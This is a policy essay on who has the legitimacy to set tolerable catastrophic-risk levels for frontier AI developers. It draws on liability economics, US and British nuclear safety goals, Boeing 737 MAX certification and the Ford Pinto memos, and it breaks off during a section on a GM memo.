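# Who May Decide How Much Risk AI Developers Impose on the Public

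## What it means to choose a level of risk for other people

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies accept that their products could contribute to a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that the industry has recognised possible harm involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More broadly, catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of control over an AI system. Most of the people harmed by such an event would not own, work for or buy from the company whose model contributed to it.

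Any company that releases a powerful model accepts some risk on the public's behalf. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that deploys a system and so accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Such a company has chosen a level of risk even if nobody there has written it down. A decision-maker's risk tolerance is the level of risk it declares it will accept and not exceed. The dispute over AI is about who has the right to declare that level. The same question arose earlier for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars.

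### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Two engineers can agree that a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing this year and still disagree about whether the town below should accept that risk. More evidence can improve their estimates of how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, but it won't settle how much risk to accept, which also depends on what the town gets from the dam, what strengthening it would cost, and who has the standing to speak for the town.

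Standard risk management separates deciding how much risk is acceptable from estimating how much risk there is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order: an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses likelihood and severity, then compares the results with the criteria. The order matters because a company that sees the estimate first has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. Setting criteria also requires judgments on which engineers have no special authority. Koessler and colleagues list some of these, such as how much to value a human life or future generations, and how cautious to be when little is known.

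Estimating a risk can never be fully separated from deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the two are harder to separate than usual with AI. Little data exists on past incidents, and Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may suggest only a very broad plausible range. Suppose honest experts put the chance of a disaster somewhere between 0.01% and 1%. Somebody must decide which end of the range to act on, and that depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger is the worse mistake. The less the experts know, the more the decision depends on values. Limits on acceptable risk can also distort the estimates, because a company that has to meet a limit has a reason to produce low ones.

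A risk threshold makes the decision to accept risk visible because it states the likelihood and severity of harm that count as too much. Developers' safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangers they test for and how they respond to the ones they find, mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold describes an ability of a model, such as giving a novice real help with a weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards. Whoever chooses it also implicitly chooses how much danger to tolerate below it, even though it reads like a technical specification. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the companies' choices as ad hoc, with limited justification. There is also no public standard for judging those choices, since nobody has published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled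 Cyber Threats* (2026).

### Where the right to decide comes from

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, which is different from the ability to make it well. Even a highly skilled surgeon has no right to operate on an unwilling patient.

The surgeon's case points to the most direct source of legitimacy, the consent of the people exposed. Patients give it when they sign a form, and climbers when they choose a mountain. Koessler and colleagues count the consent of affected individuals among the recognised conditions for accepting a risk. But consent is impractical for dangers to a whole population, because nobody can ask everyone, and if everyone had to agree, one person's refusal would close every power station. A person who dies in an epidemic that a model helped someone to start may never have used the model, so that person's consent would be missing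 even if, as a developer might argue, customers consent by using the product.

States therefore rely mostly on fair procedure: representatives, hearings, published reasons, and a chance to object before the decision. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to come out of deliberation among many parties for similar reasons. Accountability comes after the decision, when the people who made it must answer for it and can lose their positions over it. Voters can remove a government that sets a limit badly, but they can't remove a company's board, which answers to shareholders.

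The remaining ground for letting a developer choose the level of risk is that it would get good results. This is the developer's best claim, because its staff know the models better than anyone outside. But neither developers nor governments can claim to know enough alone. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points.

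The grounds for judging a risk limit can conflict. An elected government can follow every proper procedure and still adopt a reckless limit. A company may have no right to set the limit, even if the one it chooses is stricter than the public would have chosen.

### The case for a public limit

Koessler and colleagues write that regulators have "more legitimacy and better incentives" than companies to define thresholds that are good for society, which is the basic objection to company-set limits. They think this is particularly true where a company's activities cause externalities, meaning harms that fall on outsiders. Catastrophic harm from AI is one such externality. They recommend that regulators ideally define the thresholds, but they still want companies to do so if regulators don't, and to start experimenting straight away.

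The argument against letting companies alone decide how much risk is acceptable comes from older industries. Norway's petroleum regulations require each operator to set its own acceptance criteria for major accidents. Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, analysed this practice with expected utility theory, which weighs each outcome by its probability, and concluded that criteria written by industry would not in general serve society as a whole. Norway has not simply taken this advice. *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, a later report for Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator, discusses four approaches, one of which keeps the current regime with improvements. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents,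 not individual companies. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) adds that food and medicine manufacturers are not the sole judges of safety.

Company-by-company limits also leave nobody responsible for the total risk. If five developers each accept a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the public faces a chance of about 4.9%, which none of the five chose. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* identifies a related coordination problem, which is that one company's safety measures achieve less if its competitors do not match them.

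The objection makes one claim about incentives and another about legitimacy. The claim about incentives is more fully argued, but it needs qualifying. Regulators have the advantage of not profiting from a risky release. However, officials take the blame for accidents and seldom for useful products that never arrived, so they can be too strict. They can also be too lax if they grow close to an industry. The claim about legitimacy depends on regulators answering to the people at risk, not on their being wiser, and some regulators do that much better than others.

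### Firms already choose risks for others

Private firms expose strangers to danger every day, and hardly anyone says they are taking a decision that belongs to someone else. A haulage company decides whether to send its lorries out in fog, and a builder decides when to lift steel over a busy street. Officials set some rules for both but leave most of the choices to the firms, because a firm that causes harm has to pay for it.

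Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss if an accident happens. Society does best where *x* + *p(x)L* is smallest. Under strict liability, where an injurer pays for any harm it causes, a firm with enough money to pay faces this same sum and so chooses the same level of care. It also makes the right choice about whether to act at all, because it goes ahead only if its benefit exceeds the expected harm (Shavell 2005). Officials don't need to know *p(x)*, because the firm, which is in the best position to know it, does the calculation with its own money at stake.

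Insurance extends the scheme by charging firms more for dangerous conduct, which turns a remote loss into a yearly bill. Insurers can also inspect a firm or refuse to cover it. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, cites the American car insurers that funded an institute to develop safety technology and rate the crashworthiness of vehicles. Insurers can adjust premiums as evidence comes in, which is attractive because AI changes faster than legislators can write laws. Developers also have a commercial reason to fix a chatbot that invents facts, because it loses them customers.

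Some who favour private governance think liability for AI already reaches too far, since a developer cannot control everything people do with a general-purpose tool. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes shielding participating developers from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over misuse by users, while leaving their other legal liabilities in place. But deliberate misuse is one of the main routes to catastrophe, so the private scheme would have to replace the incentive to prevent it that those claims had provided.

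As an account of ordinary accidents all this is persuasive. Its weakness is an assumption about money.

### When the damage exceeds what a firm can pay

A party that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes is "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because it loses everything either way. In the formula, the firm's assets replace *L*, so the firm takes too little care, or none if its assets are low enough. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that plans a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build a plant it should not build, and may then spend too little on safety.

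A negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less than due care, partly solves this problem. Due care frees a firm from liability entirely, so even a firm whose assets fall somewhat short of the possible loss will take it. But a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. It therefore has little reason to ask whether the activity is worth its dangers, which is the main question for a developer deciding on a release. A court also has to decide what care was due, so a public body still sets the standard, but only after the harm has occurred.

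Firms will not buy full insurance voluntarily either. If Shavell's injurer did, seven-tenths of the premium would cover the $70,000 it would never have had to pay. A law could require the firm to buy full cover, which works if insurers can observe how careful the firm is. If they cannot, full cover removes the firm's reason to be careful. Little cover exists for AI in any case. Trout reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

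Whether a frontier developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout tested a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On figures from mid-2025, now out of date, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly have paid, while many start-ups plausibly could not. Trout thought judgment-proofness mattered less than the race for market share, and had a gut feeling that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That intuition is reasonable, and if it is right, money damages are a weak restraint even on firms that can pay. But a disaster could cause more harm than insurers can cover, and every developer is judgment-proof against losses of many trillions of dollars.

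Some defendants are never brought to court. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this failure from inability to pay. After an AI-assisted attack, for example, investigators might not be able to establish which model the attacker used. Market pressure is also weakest in such cases, because the victims may not be customers of any AI developer.

Shavell considered the other remedies, including minimum asset requirements, liability for parent companies, criminal penalties and direct safety regulation, and found a flaw in each. Regulation is only as good as the authority's ability to devise it. A firm that follows the rules can also still engage in a dangerous activity too much, because it does not bear the expected losses.

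### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer is about to release a model. The release will earn the developer $10 billion and bring everyone else $40 billion of benefits, whether or not a catastrophe follows. A catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion in total, but the developer can lose only the $500 billion it is worth.

The developer breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 2%, because 2% of its $500 billion loss equals its $10 billion gain. Society breaks even at 0.5%, because 0.5% of its $10 trillion loss equals its $50 billion gain. Between those two figures, the release has a positive expected value for the developer but a negative one for society. At 1%, for example, the developer's expected gain is $5 billion and society's expected loss is $50 billion. A developer can therefore be honest and careful, estimate the risk perfectly, and still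 make the wrong decision about whether to accept it.

Now suppose the benefit to others is $400 billion, perhaps because the model speeds up medical research. The developer's calculation doesn't change, so it still won't release the model if the risk is above 2%, but society's break-even risk rises to 4.1%. At a 3% risk, the developer would hold back a release with an expected value to society of $110 billion. So leaving the choice to the developer can also produce too much caution.

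| Invented case | Developer's break-even | Society's break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Others gain $40 billion | 2% | 0.5% |
| Others gain $400 billion | 2% | 4.1% |
| Others gain $40 billion; developer can and must pay the full $10 trillion | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The last row shows why unlimited liability would not fully solve the problem even if a firm could pay. The developer would bear the whole loss but receive only a fifth of the gain, so it would stop far too early. Shavell's result that full liability leads to the right decision holds when the injurer receives the whole benefit of the activity, which is rarely true of a widely useful technology.

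Break-even points are a limited guide because calculating them means putting a monetary value on deaths and assuming that *p* is known, without considering who gains and who dies. A society might reasonably set its limit below the break-even point, especially where the harm is irreversible. A break-even point of 4.1% also would not mean that anyone had agreed to that chance of catastrophe.

### Four questions for each case

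Industries and governments have divided these decisions in very different ways, and four questions are useful for comparing them. Who bears the risk, and do the same people benefit? Who chose the level of risk, whether by declaring a tolerance or just by going ahead? What procedure did they use, and did the people exposed have any part in it? Who can overrule the choice, both before and after the harm happens?

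## How nuclear regulators set tolerable risk in public

Nuclear regulators were deciding how much risk a power company may impose on its neighbours decades before the same question arose for AI developers. In the 1980s the American and British regulators each proposed numbers for tolerable risk and asked the public to comment on them. Both processes took years, and officials kept most of the authority over the final decision.

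### The American safety goals

Congress required "adequate protection" of public health and safety in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 but left the regulator to decide what that meant. For two decades officials licensed reactors without calculating the chance of a serious accident, because nobody had a method. Instead, they assumed pessimistic versions of hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection, an approach engineers call defence in depth. A method for calculating the risk from a whole plant arrived only in 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 Nuclear Regulatory Commission history by Hossein Nourbakhsh.

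In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power. Seven weeks later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended that the NRC consider numerical safety goals. Two inquiries into the accident also told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. In October 1980 the committee drew up trial goals with two numbers for each risk, a level that the NRC should refuse to accept and a lower one for plants to aim at. Nourbakhsh describes choosing such numbers as a predominantly social and political task, and treats calculating the risk as a separate, technical one.

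In 1981 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission held workshops in California and West Virginia for people from industry, public interest groups and universities. It published a proposed policy for comment in February 1982 and issued a revised one in 1983 for a two-year trial. During the trial, staff could not use the policy's safety goals to license plants, and nobody could litigate the goals in the commission's hearings. Staff instead reviewed a few past decisions and found that the goals would not have changed most of them. The commissioners adopted the final policy in August 1986, though two of those who agreed to it added their own views.

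The NRC's 1982 draft applied the cancer goal to everyone within 50 miles of a plant. The final version uses 10 miles, which is stricter because people farther away, who face little risk, no longer lower the average. The NRC also dropped the draft's numerical limit on core melts, which was 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

### What 0.1% means as a yearly probability

The 1986 policy sets two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity in other viable ways. The policy also sets two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant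 should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Multiplying these percentages by background death rates gives probabilities. If a person's chance of dying in some other accident is about 1 in 2,000 a year, 0.1% of it is 1 in 2 million, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of dying of cancer is about 1 in 500 a year, 0.1% of it is 1 in 500,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. Both figures appear in guidance for new types of reactor that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, wrote in 2019 and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission endorsed with clarifications in 2020. In a town of 10,000 people who all bore the full cancer risk, the plant would cause an average of one cancer death every fifty years.

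This rule limits the risk to each person, not the total number of deaths. If ten million people lived within ten miles of the plant, it could cause twenty expected cancer deaths a year and still meet the objective. That may be acceptable for reactors, which regulators can keep away from cities, but it would work badly for AI. A catastrophe that killed one in every thousand people worldwide would kill about eight million. If it had a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year, each person's annual risk of dying in it would be 1 in 2 million, which just meets the NRC's figure for prompt deaths. An AI regulator who copied that figure would permit a risk that very few people would knowingly accept.

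The NRC tried to limit large accidents directly. The 1986 policy includes a proposed guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but the commissioners did not define "large". Staff spent several years on a definition and found that, at that frequency, any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health objectives. In 1993 the commissioners let them stop. Anyone drafting a limit on "catastrophic" AI events will probably face the same difficulty, because a probability limit is of little use until people agree on which events count.

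The goals are also not binding on individual plants. A plant has to comply with the NRC's regulations, and the NRC uses the goals to judge whether those regulations are good enough. The commissioners wrote in 1986 that the goals did not replace regulations and could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. In 1990 they called the core-damage figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year a useful benchmark, but ruled that risk calculations were still too uncertain for numerical objectives to serve as licensing requirements. These decisions contradict *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation that Eva Behrens and Bengüsu Özcan wrote for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. The paper says the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a core-damage risk below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a large-release risk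 below 1 in a million.

### Sizewell B and the tolerability of risk

Britain's figures for tolerable risk came out of a planning dispute over Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor that the state-owned utility, the Central Electricity Generating Board, wanted to build on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield held a public inquiry that ran from 11 January 1983 to 7 March 1985, according to the library record in Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. The utility and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), each had their own safety criteria, and Layfield wanted them to remove the avoidable inconsistencies. He also thought the public had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety.

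Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) then published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* on 4 February 1988, with comments due by 6 May (Hansard, 1988). Officials published the comments within a year. Michael Barnes then examined the document at another inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, and the HSE issued a revised version in 1992.

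Some experts had opposed this openness because they thought the numbers were too uncertain and too difficult for most people, or that public discussion would only stir up objections to things that did not really bother anyone. The Health and Safety Executive replied that many people were bothered, and that people who bear a risk are entitled to the best technical advice about it. By its definition, a risk is "acceptable" if people will take it pretty much as it is. People "tolerate" a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect further reductions where possible.

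The HSE based its limits on risks that people already ran. It found that the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year, so it made that the limit for workers. It set the public limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, partly because workers know about their risks and have some choice about them. The public limit happened to equal the average risk of dying in a road accident. Barnes wanted 1 in 100,000 for Hinkley Point. The HSE kept its general limit for industry but adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, while conceding that the risk to a few people living nearby might be slightly higher.

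| Yearly risk of death | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Workers in any industry | Most that the HSE would tolerate |
| 1 in 10,000 | Any member of the public near a large industrial plant | Most that the HSE would tolerate |
| 1 in 100,000 | Any member of the public near a new nuclear station | HSE benchmark |
| 1 in 500,000 | Average person within ten miles of a US plant (cancer) | NRC goal |
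| 1 in 1 million | Any individual | Broadly acceptable to the HSE |
| 1 in 2 million | Average person within one mile of a US plant (prompt death) | NRC goal |

The American figures are goals for the average person living near a plant, while the British figures apply to any individual, including the most exposed, so the lower American figures are not necessarily stricter.

If a British plant's risk falls between the limit and the broadly acceptable level, the operator must still make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator has to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and it must be willing to spend more the closer the plant is to the limit. In an invented example, a new valve would prevent £1 million of expected harm. An operator just under the limit might have to fit the valve even at £5 million, while one near the broadly acceptable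 level could refuse at a much lower price. ALARP is useful when nobody is sure the limit is right, because the operator must keep looking for improvements anyway.

The Health and Safety Executive had more trouble limiting the total risk from many plants. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it thought that specifying a maximum number of reactors was difficult or impossible, because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and competing utilities might propose their stations one at a time. It instead used a limit for each plant, and it excluded from its calculations the French reactors that could affect southern Britain. A public regulator, unlike any single company, can consider the risks from several companies together, but it may still end up approving each company's risks separately.

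### Why these decisions had authority

No electorate voted on the 0.1% or 1 in 10,000 figures. Any legitimacy the numbers have comes from the laws that empower the regulators, their published reasons, the chance to object, and their power to stop a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stressed that Congress gave it only one mission, to ensure that civilian nuclear power adequately protected the public and the environment. In Britain, ministers answered to Parliament for nuclear safety and could direct the HSE in a specific matter.

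The power to refuse matters most, because without it a regulator's judgement of tolerable risk would not bind operators. A British operator needed a site licence before it could start building, then the inspectors' consent at important steps in construction, commissioning and operation, and each time it restarted a reactor after a periodic shutdown. The inspectors could also attach conditions to the licence, and according to Hansard (1987) they carried out two of Layfield's recommendations this way. The Health and Safety Executive wrote that, for the most serious risks, an employer had to meet the basic standard even if doing so put it out of business.

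The regulators' published reasons were sensible, but they could also have supported other numbers. The NRC chose 0.1% because it thought people living near a plant would have no special concern about a risk that low. Another commission could have picked 1% or 0.01% and defended it in much the same words. Britain's factor of ten between workers and the public has the same weakness. Still, because the regulators published their reasoning, Barnes could examine it and argue for a stricter number, and he partly succeeded.

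Most people near a reactor never attended a workshop or sent in a comment, so consultation did not amount to consent. Yet they bear more of the risk than distant customers who use the same electricity. The HSE acknowledged the limits of its authority and ended its document by leaving Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

Industry was involved in both processes. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the HSE, had members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public, although the law barred it from instructing the HSE in any particular licensing case. In the United States, the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, presented its own goals to a subcommittee of the NRC's advisers in July 1980, four months before the advisers issued theirs. Both sets included a core-melt frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.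 That doesn't show who influenced whom, since engineers working on the same problem may well arrive at the same round number. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, and General Electric later set a stricter target than the regulator's, a core-damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 for new designs. The NRC applauded it but declined to make it a requirement.

A more serious complaint is that the NRC did not always enforce its own rules. A limit that a regulator adopts in public protects nobody if it is not enforced. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of a "pro-industry tilt" and reported that some high-priority safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS's Standard for Nuclear Power Safety* complained that nearly four dozen operating reactors had never met fire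 protection rules that the NRC adopted in 1981. Both groups campaign on the subject, so their tone is no surprise.

### When a company checks its own work

Behrens and Özcan found that in all four of the older industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. In AI they found mainly voluntary commitments, with both the dangers and the responses loosely defined. They wrote while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force. Their contrast is broadly right about who sets the limit, but it overstates how separate the roles are in the older industries, where regulators delegate much of the checking to the companies.

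Aviation shows how badly this can go. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf. In March 2017 it certified Boeing's 737 MAX, which had new flight-control software called MCAS. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

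The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the arrangement did not ensure that the Boeing employees doing certification work were independent enough. The House committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture" and argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the system was fundamentally flawed. Good Morning America reported that the head of the FAA, Stephen Dickson, disputed that the system was broken but conceded that it could improve. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Roger Wicker, also found fault, concluding that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests even while the agency was recertifying the aircraft.

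The FAA, not Boeing, still set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, so the 737 MAX is evidence about how limits are checked. A public limit gives little protection if the company estimates the risk, its own employees review the estimate, and the regulator does not understand it. A government that adopted a strict limit for AI could run into the same problem, because it would still depend on the developers for most of the measurements.

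Delegation can also work when it is narrow. In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that, in the more likely severe accidents, the containment building around certain new reactors should remain a reliable, leak-tight barrier for about 24 hours after core damage begins. The NRC said one way to show this for a metal containment was to meet stress limits in a code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private professional body. The commissioners chose the outcome and how long it had to last, and left the engineers to say how much stress metal can take. A company can't quietly loosen a code that its whole profession uses, and the NRC keeps copies of the codes it relies on in a library open to the public. This makes it clear who decided what, although only a core-damage accident could prove that the arrangement protects people.

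### Regulating before anyone can calculate the odds

A government can limit the risks of AI before anyone can measure them. American officials licensed reactors for about twenty years before they had a way to calculate the risk. The designers of Britain's first nuclear stations had no such method either, so they made the equipment very robust and added layers of protection. A regulator doesn't need probabilities to require permission, make the company set out its safety case, or halt work at fixed stages. For AI, the stages might be the start of a large training run, use inside the company, and public release.

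Early nuclear regulators could put an upper bound on how bad an accident could be. A reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, and the Health and Safety Executive could explain from physics why a power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb. Officials could therefore assume a very bad accident and require protection against it. Nobody can yet give a comparable bound for a highly capable AI system. Without one, pessimistic assumptions are much less useful, because a regulator who assumes the worst has a reason to forbid everything.

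The later calculations depend on data that AI lacks. In a simplified example from the HSE, a reactor's main water pumps fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 10 million chance per year that both fail together. The first figure comes from the record of similar pumps, and the second from experience, experiments and analysis. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Identical backups share design faults, and the HSE noted that even programmers working separately on the same problem sometimes make similar mistakes. The same concern applies when a developer relies on one AI model to monitor another built in much the same way.

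The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goals also leave out sabotage. The commission excluded it in 1983 because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and promised to keep that risk very low by other means. Deliberate misuse is one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so a government that copied the goals unchanged would miss much of the danger.

The NRC's trial period would be easier to copy. Before making limits for AI binding, a government could publish a draft, ask officials to apply it to models companies have already released, and find out which releases it would have stopped. The public could then argue about actual cases instead of abstract percentages.

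Britain's regulation of software in nuclear plants may be the most useful precedent. By 1992 computers were starting to control reactors, and their programs were too complex for anyone to test every combination of inputs. The Health and Safety Executive considered about 1 failure in 10,000 demands the lowest rate that anyone could justifiably claim for such a system. Where a computer handled emergency shutdown in a modern plant, the regulator insisted on a simpler, hardwired system as well. Operators could therefore use software that nobody fully understood, as long as safety did not depend on it alone.

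## Ford, General Motors and the price put on deaths

Nuclear regulators published their figures for tolerable risk and let people argue with them. American car makers did similar calculations privately in the 1970s, and the public learned of them from journalists and trial lawyers. The best known is in a 1973 Ford memo, in which the company's analysts valued a life at $200,000. The memo was not about whether to sell the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end crash, although many people remember it as the calculation that persuaded Ford to do so. Ford did, however, make a decision about the Pinto that is hard to defend.

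### The sums in the Ford memo

In the memo "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires", Ford's analysts assessed whether an $11 change to reduce fuel leaks was worth making on every new car and light truck. They put a fixed price on each death, injury and burned vehicle the change would prevent, and compared the total with the cost of the change. The magazine Mother Jones (1977) printed the figures.

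| Item | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars to change | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks to change | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
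| **All costs** | | | **$137.5 million** |

The cost was nearly three times the benefit, so by this reckoning the change was not worth making. But the result depends heavily on the price assigned to a death. With the other prices unchanged, the change breaks even if a death is priced at about $690,000.

Economists would now put a much higher price on each death, based on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $910 a year for taking on a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation was using that figure, known as the value of a statistical life, when the economist Viscusi (2015) reviewed the car makers' calculations in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*. He puts such values at roughly ten times a worker's lost earnings, which made up most of Ford's $200,000.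 At $2 million a death, ten times Ford's figure, the benefits in Ford's memo rise to about $374 million, far more than the cost of the change.

### Schwartz's correction

Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of waiting eight years to make cheap improvements to the Pinto because a cost-benefit analysis showed they would not be profitable. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, rebutted that account in his 1991 law review article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*.

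The memo dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford prepared it because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, was considering a rule on the subject. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales by all manufacturers in the United States, not just Ford. The analysts were estimating losses to society as a whole, not what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits. Overlawyered, a website critical of litigation, stresses the point about lawsuits in its summary of Schwartz (*Posts Tagged 'Ford'*).

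NHTSA calculated the figure of $200,000 per death in a 1972 study of what road accidents cost society, which Ford's memo cites. Viscusi instead traces the figure to typical court awards. It was too low on either account, but if NHTSA supplied it, Ford was answering its regulator with the regulator's own figure. Contrary to the popular version of the story, Ford could not have used the memo to settle the Pinto's original design, because the memo dates from 1973 and Ford began designing the car in 1968 and was selling it by 1971.

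### What the Pinto jury heard

On 28 May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. Another car hit it from behind, and it caught fire. Gray died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns over his whole body. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Gray's family received $559,680. The trial judge told Grimshaw to accept $3.5 million in punitive damages or face a new trial, and the Court of Appeals of California upheld that result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) after both sides appealed.

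Viscusi writes that the plaintiffs used the 1973 memo in court to make Ford look callous. But the appeal judges relied on other evidence when they described what Ford's managers knew. Ford's own tests had shown that the tank could puncture when a Pinto hit a fixed barrier at 21 miles an hour. A 1970 report said that meeting a proposed federal standard would probably mean moving fuel tanks to a protected location, and that Ford had no plans to do so. A 1971 report set out the savings from delaying even minimal changes. Harley Copp, who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead anyway to save money.

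The court also listed what the remedies would have cost. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have strengthened the rear of the Pinto enough to protect the fuel tank when a car the size of the one that hit Gray struck it at 34 to 38 miles an hour. The car that hit Gray had slowed to between 28 and 37. These facts are the plaintiffs' version, because an appeal court has to read the evidence in favour of the side that won.

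Over two million Pintos were on the road by 1977, so the $15.30 package would have cost about $31 million. If each death is valued at $200,000, the package would have had to prevent about 150 deaths to pay for itself, ignoring injuries. At $2 million per death, 15 would have been enough. Ford's managers apparently decided without doing any such calculation, and so without stating how many deaths they were willing to risk.

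Schwartz's correction therefore does more to defend the memo than to defend Ford. Pinto buyers shared in the saving, since Ford wanted to sell the car for no more than $2,000, but they did not know what the tests had shown. Grimshaw was not a buyer. Successive levels of Ford's management approved the design, and no one outside the company took part. NHTSA had proposed a rear-impact standard but had not yet imposed one, so it was left to the courts to object after people had been harmed. Indiana prosecuted Ford over a later Pinto crash. The law professor Richard Epstein recounts that public feeling was so strong that Ford had the trial moved some fifty miles. The jury acquitted the company in 1980.

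### The Ivey memo and a $4.8 billion verdict

Edward Ivey, an engineer, did a similar calculation for General Motors (GM) in 1973. He also valued a death at $200,000, and concluded that preventing every fuel-fed fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He cautioned that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively", and that no car running on flammable fuel could be safe from fire in every accident.

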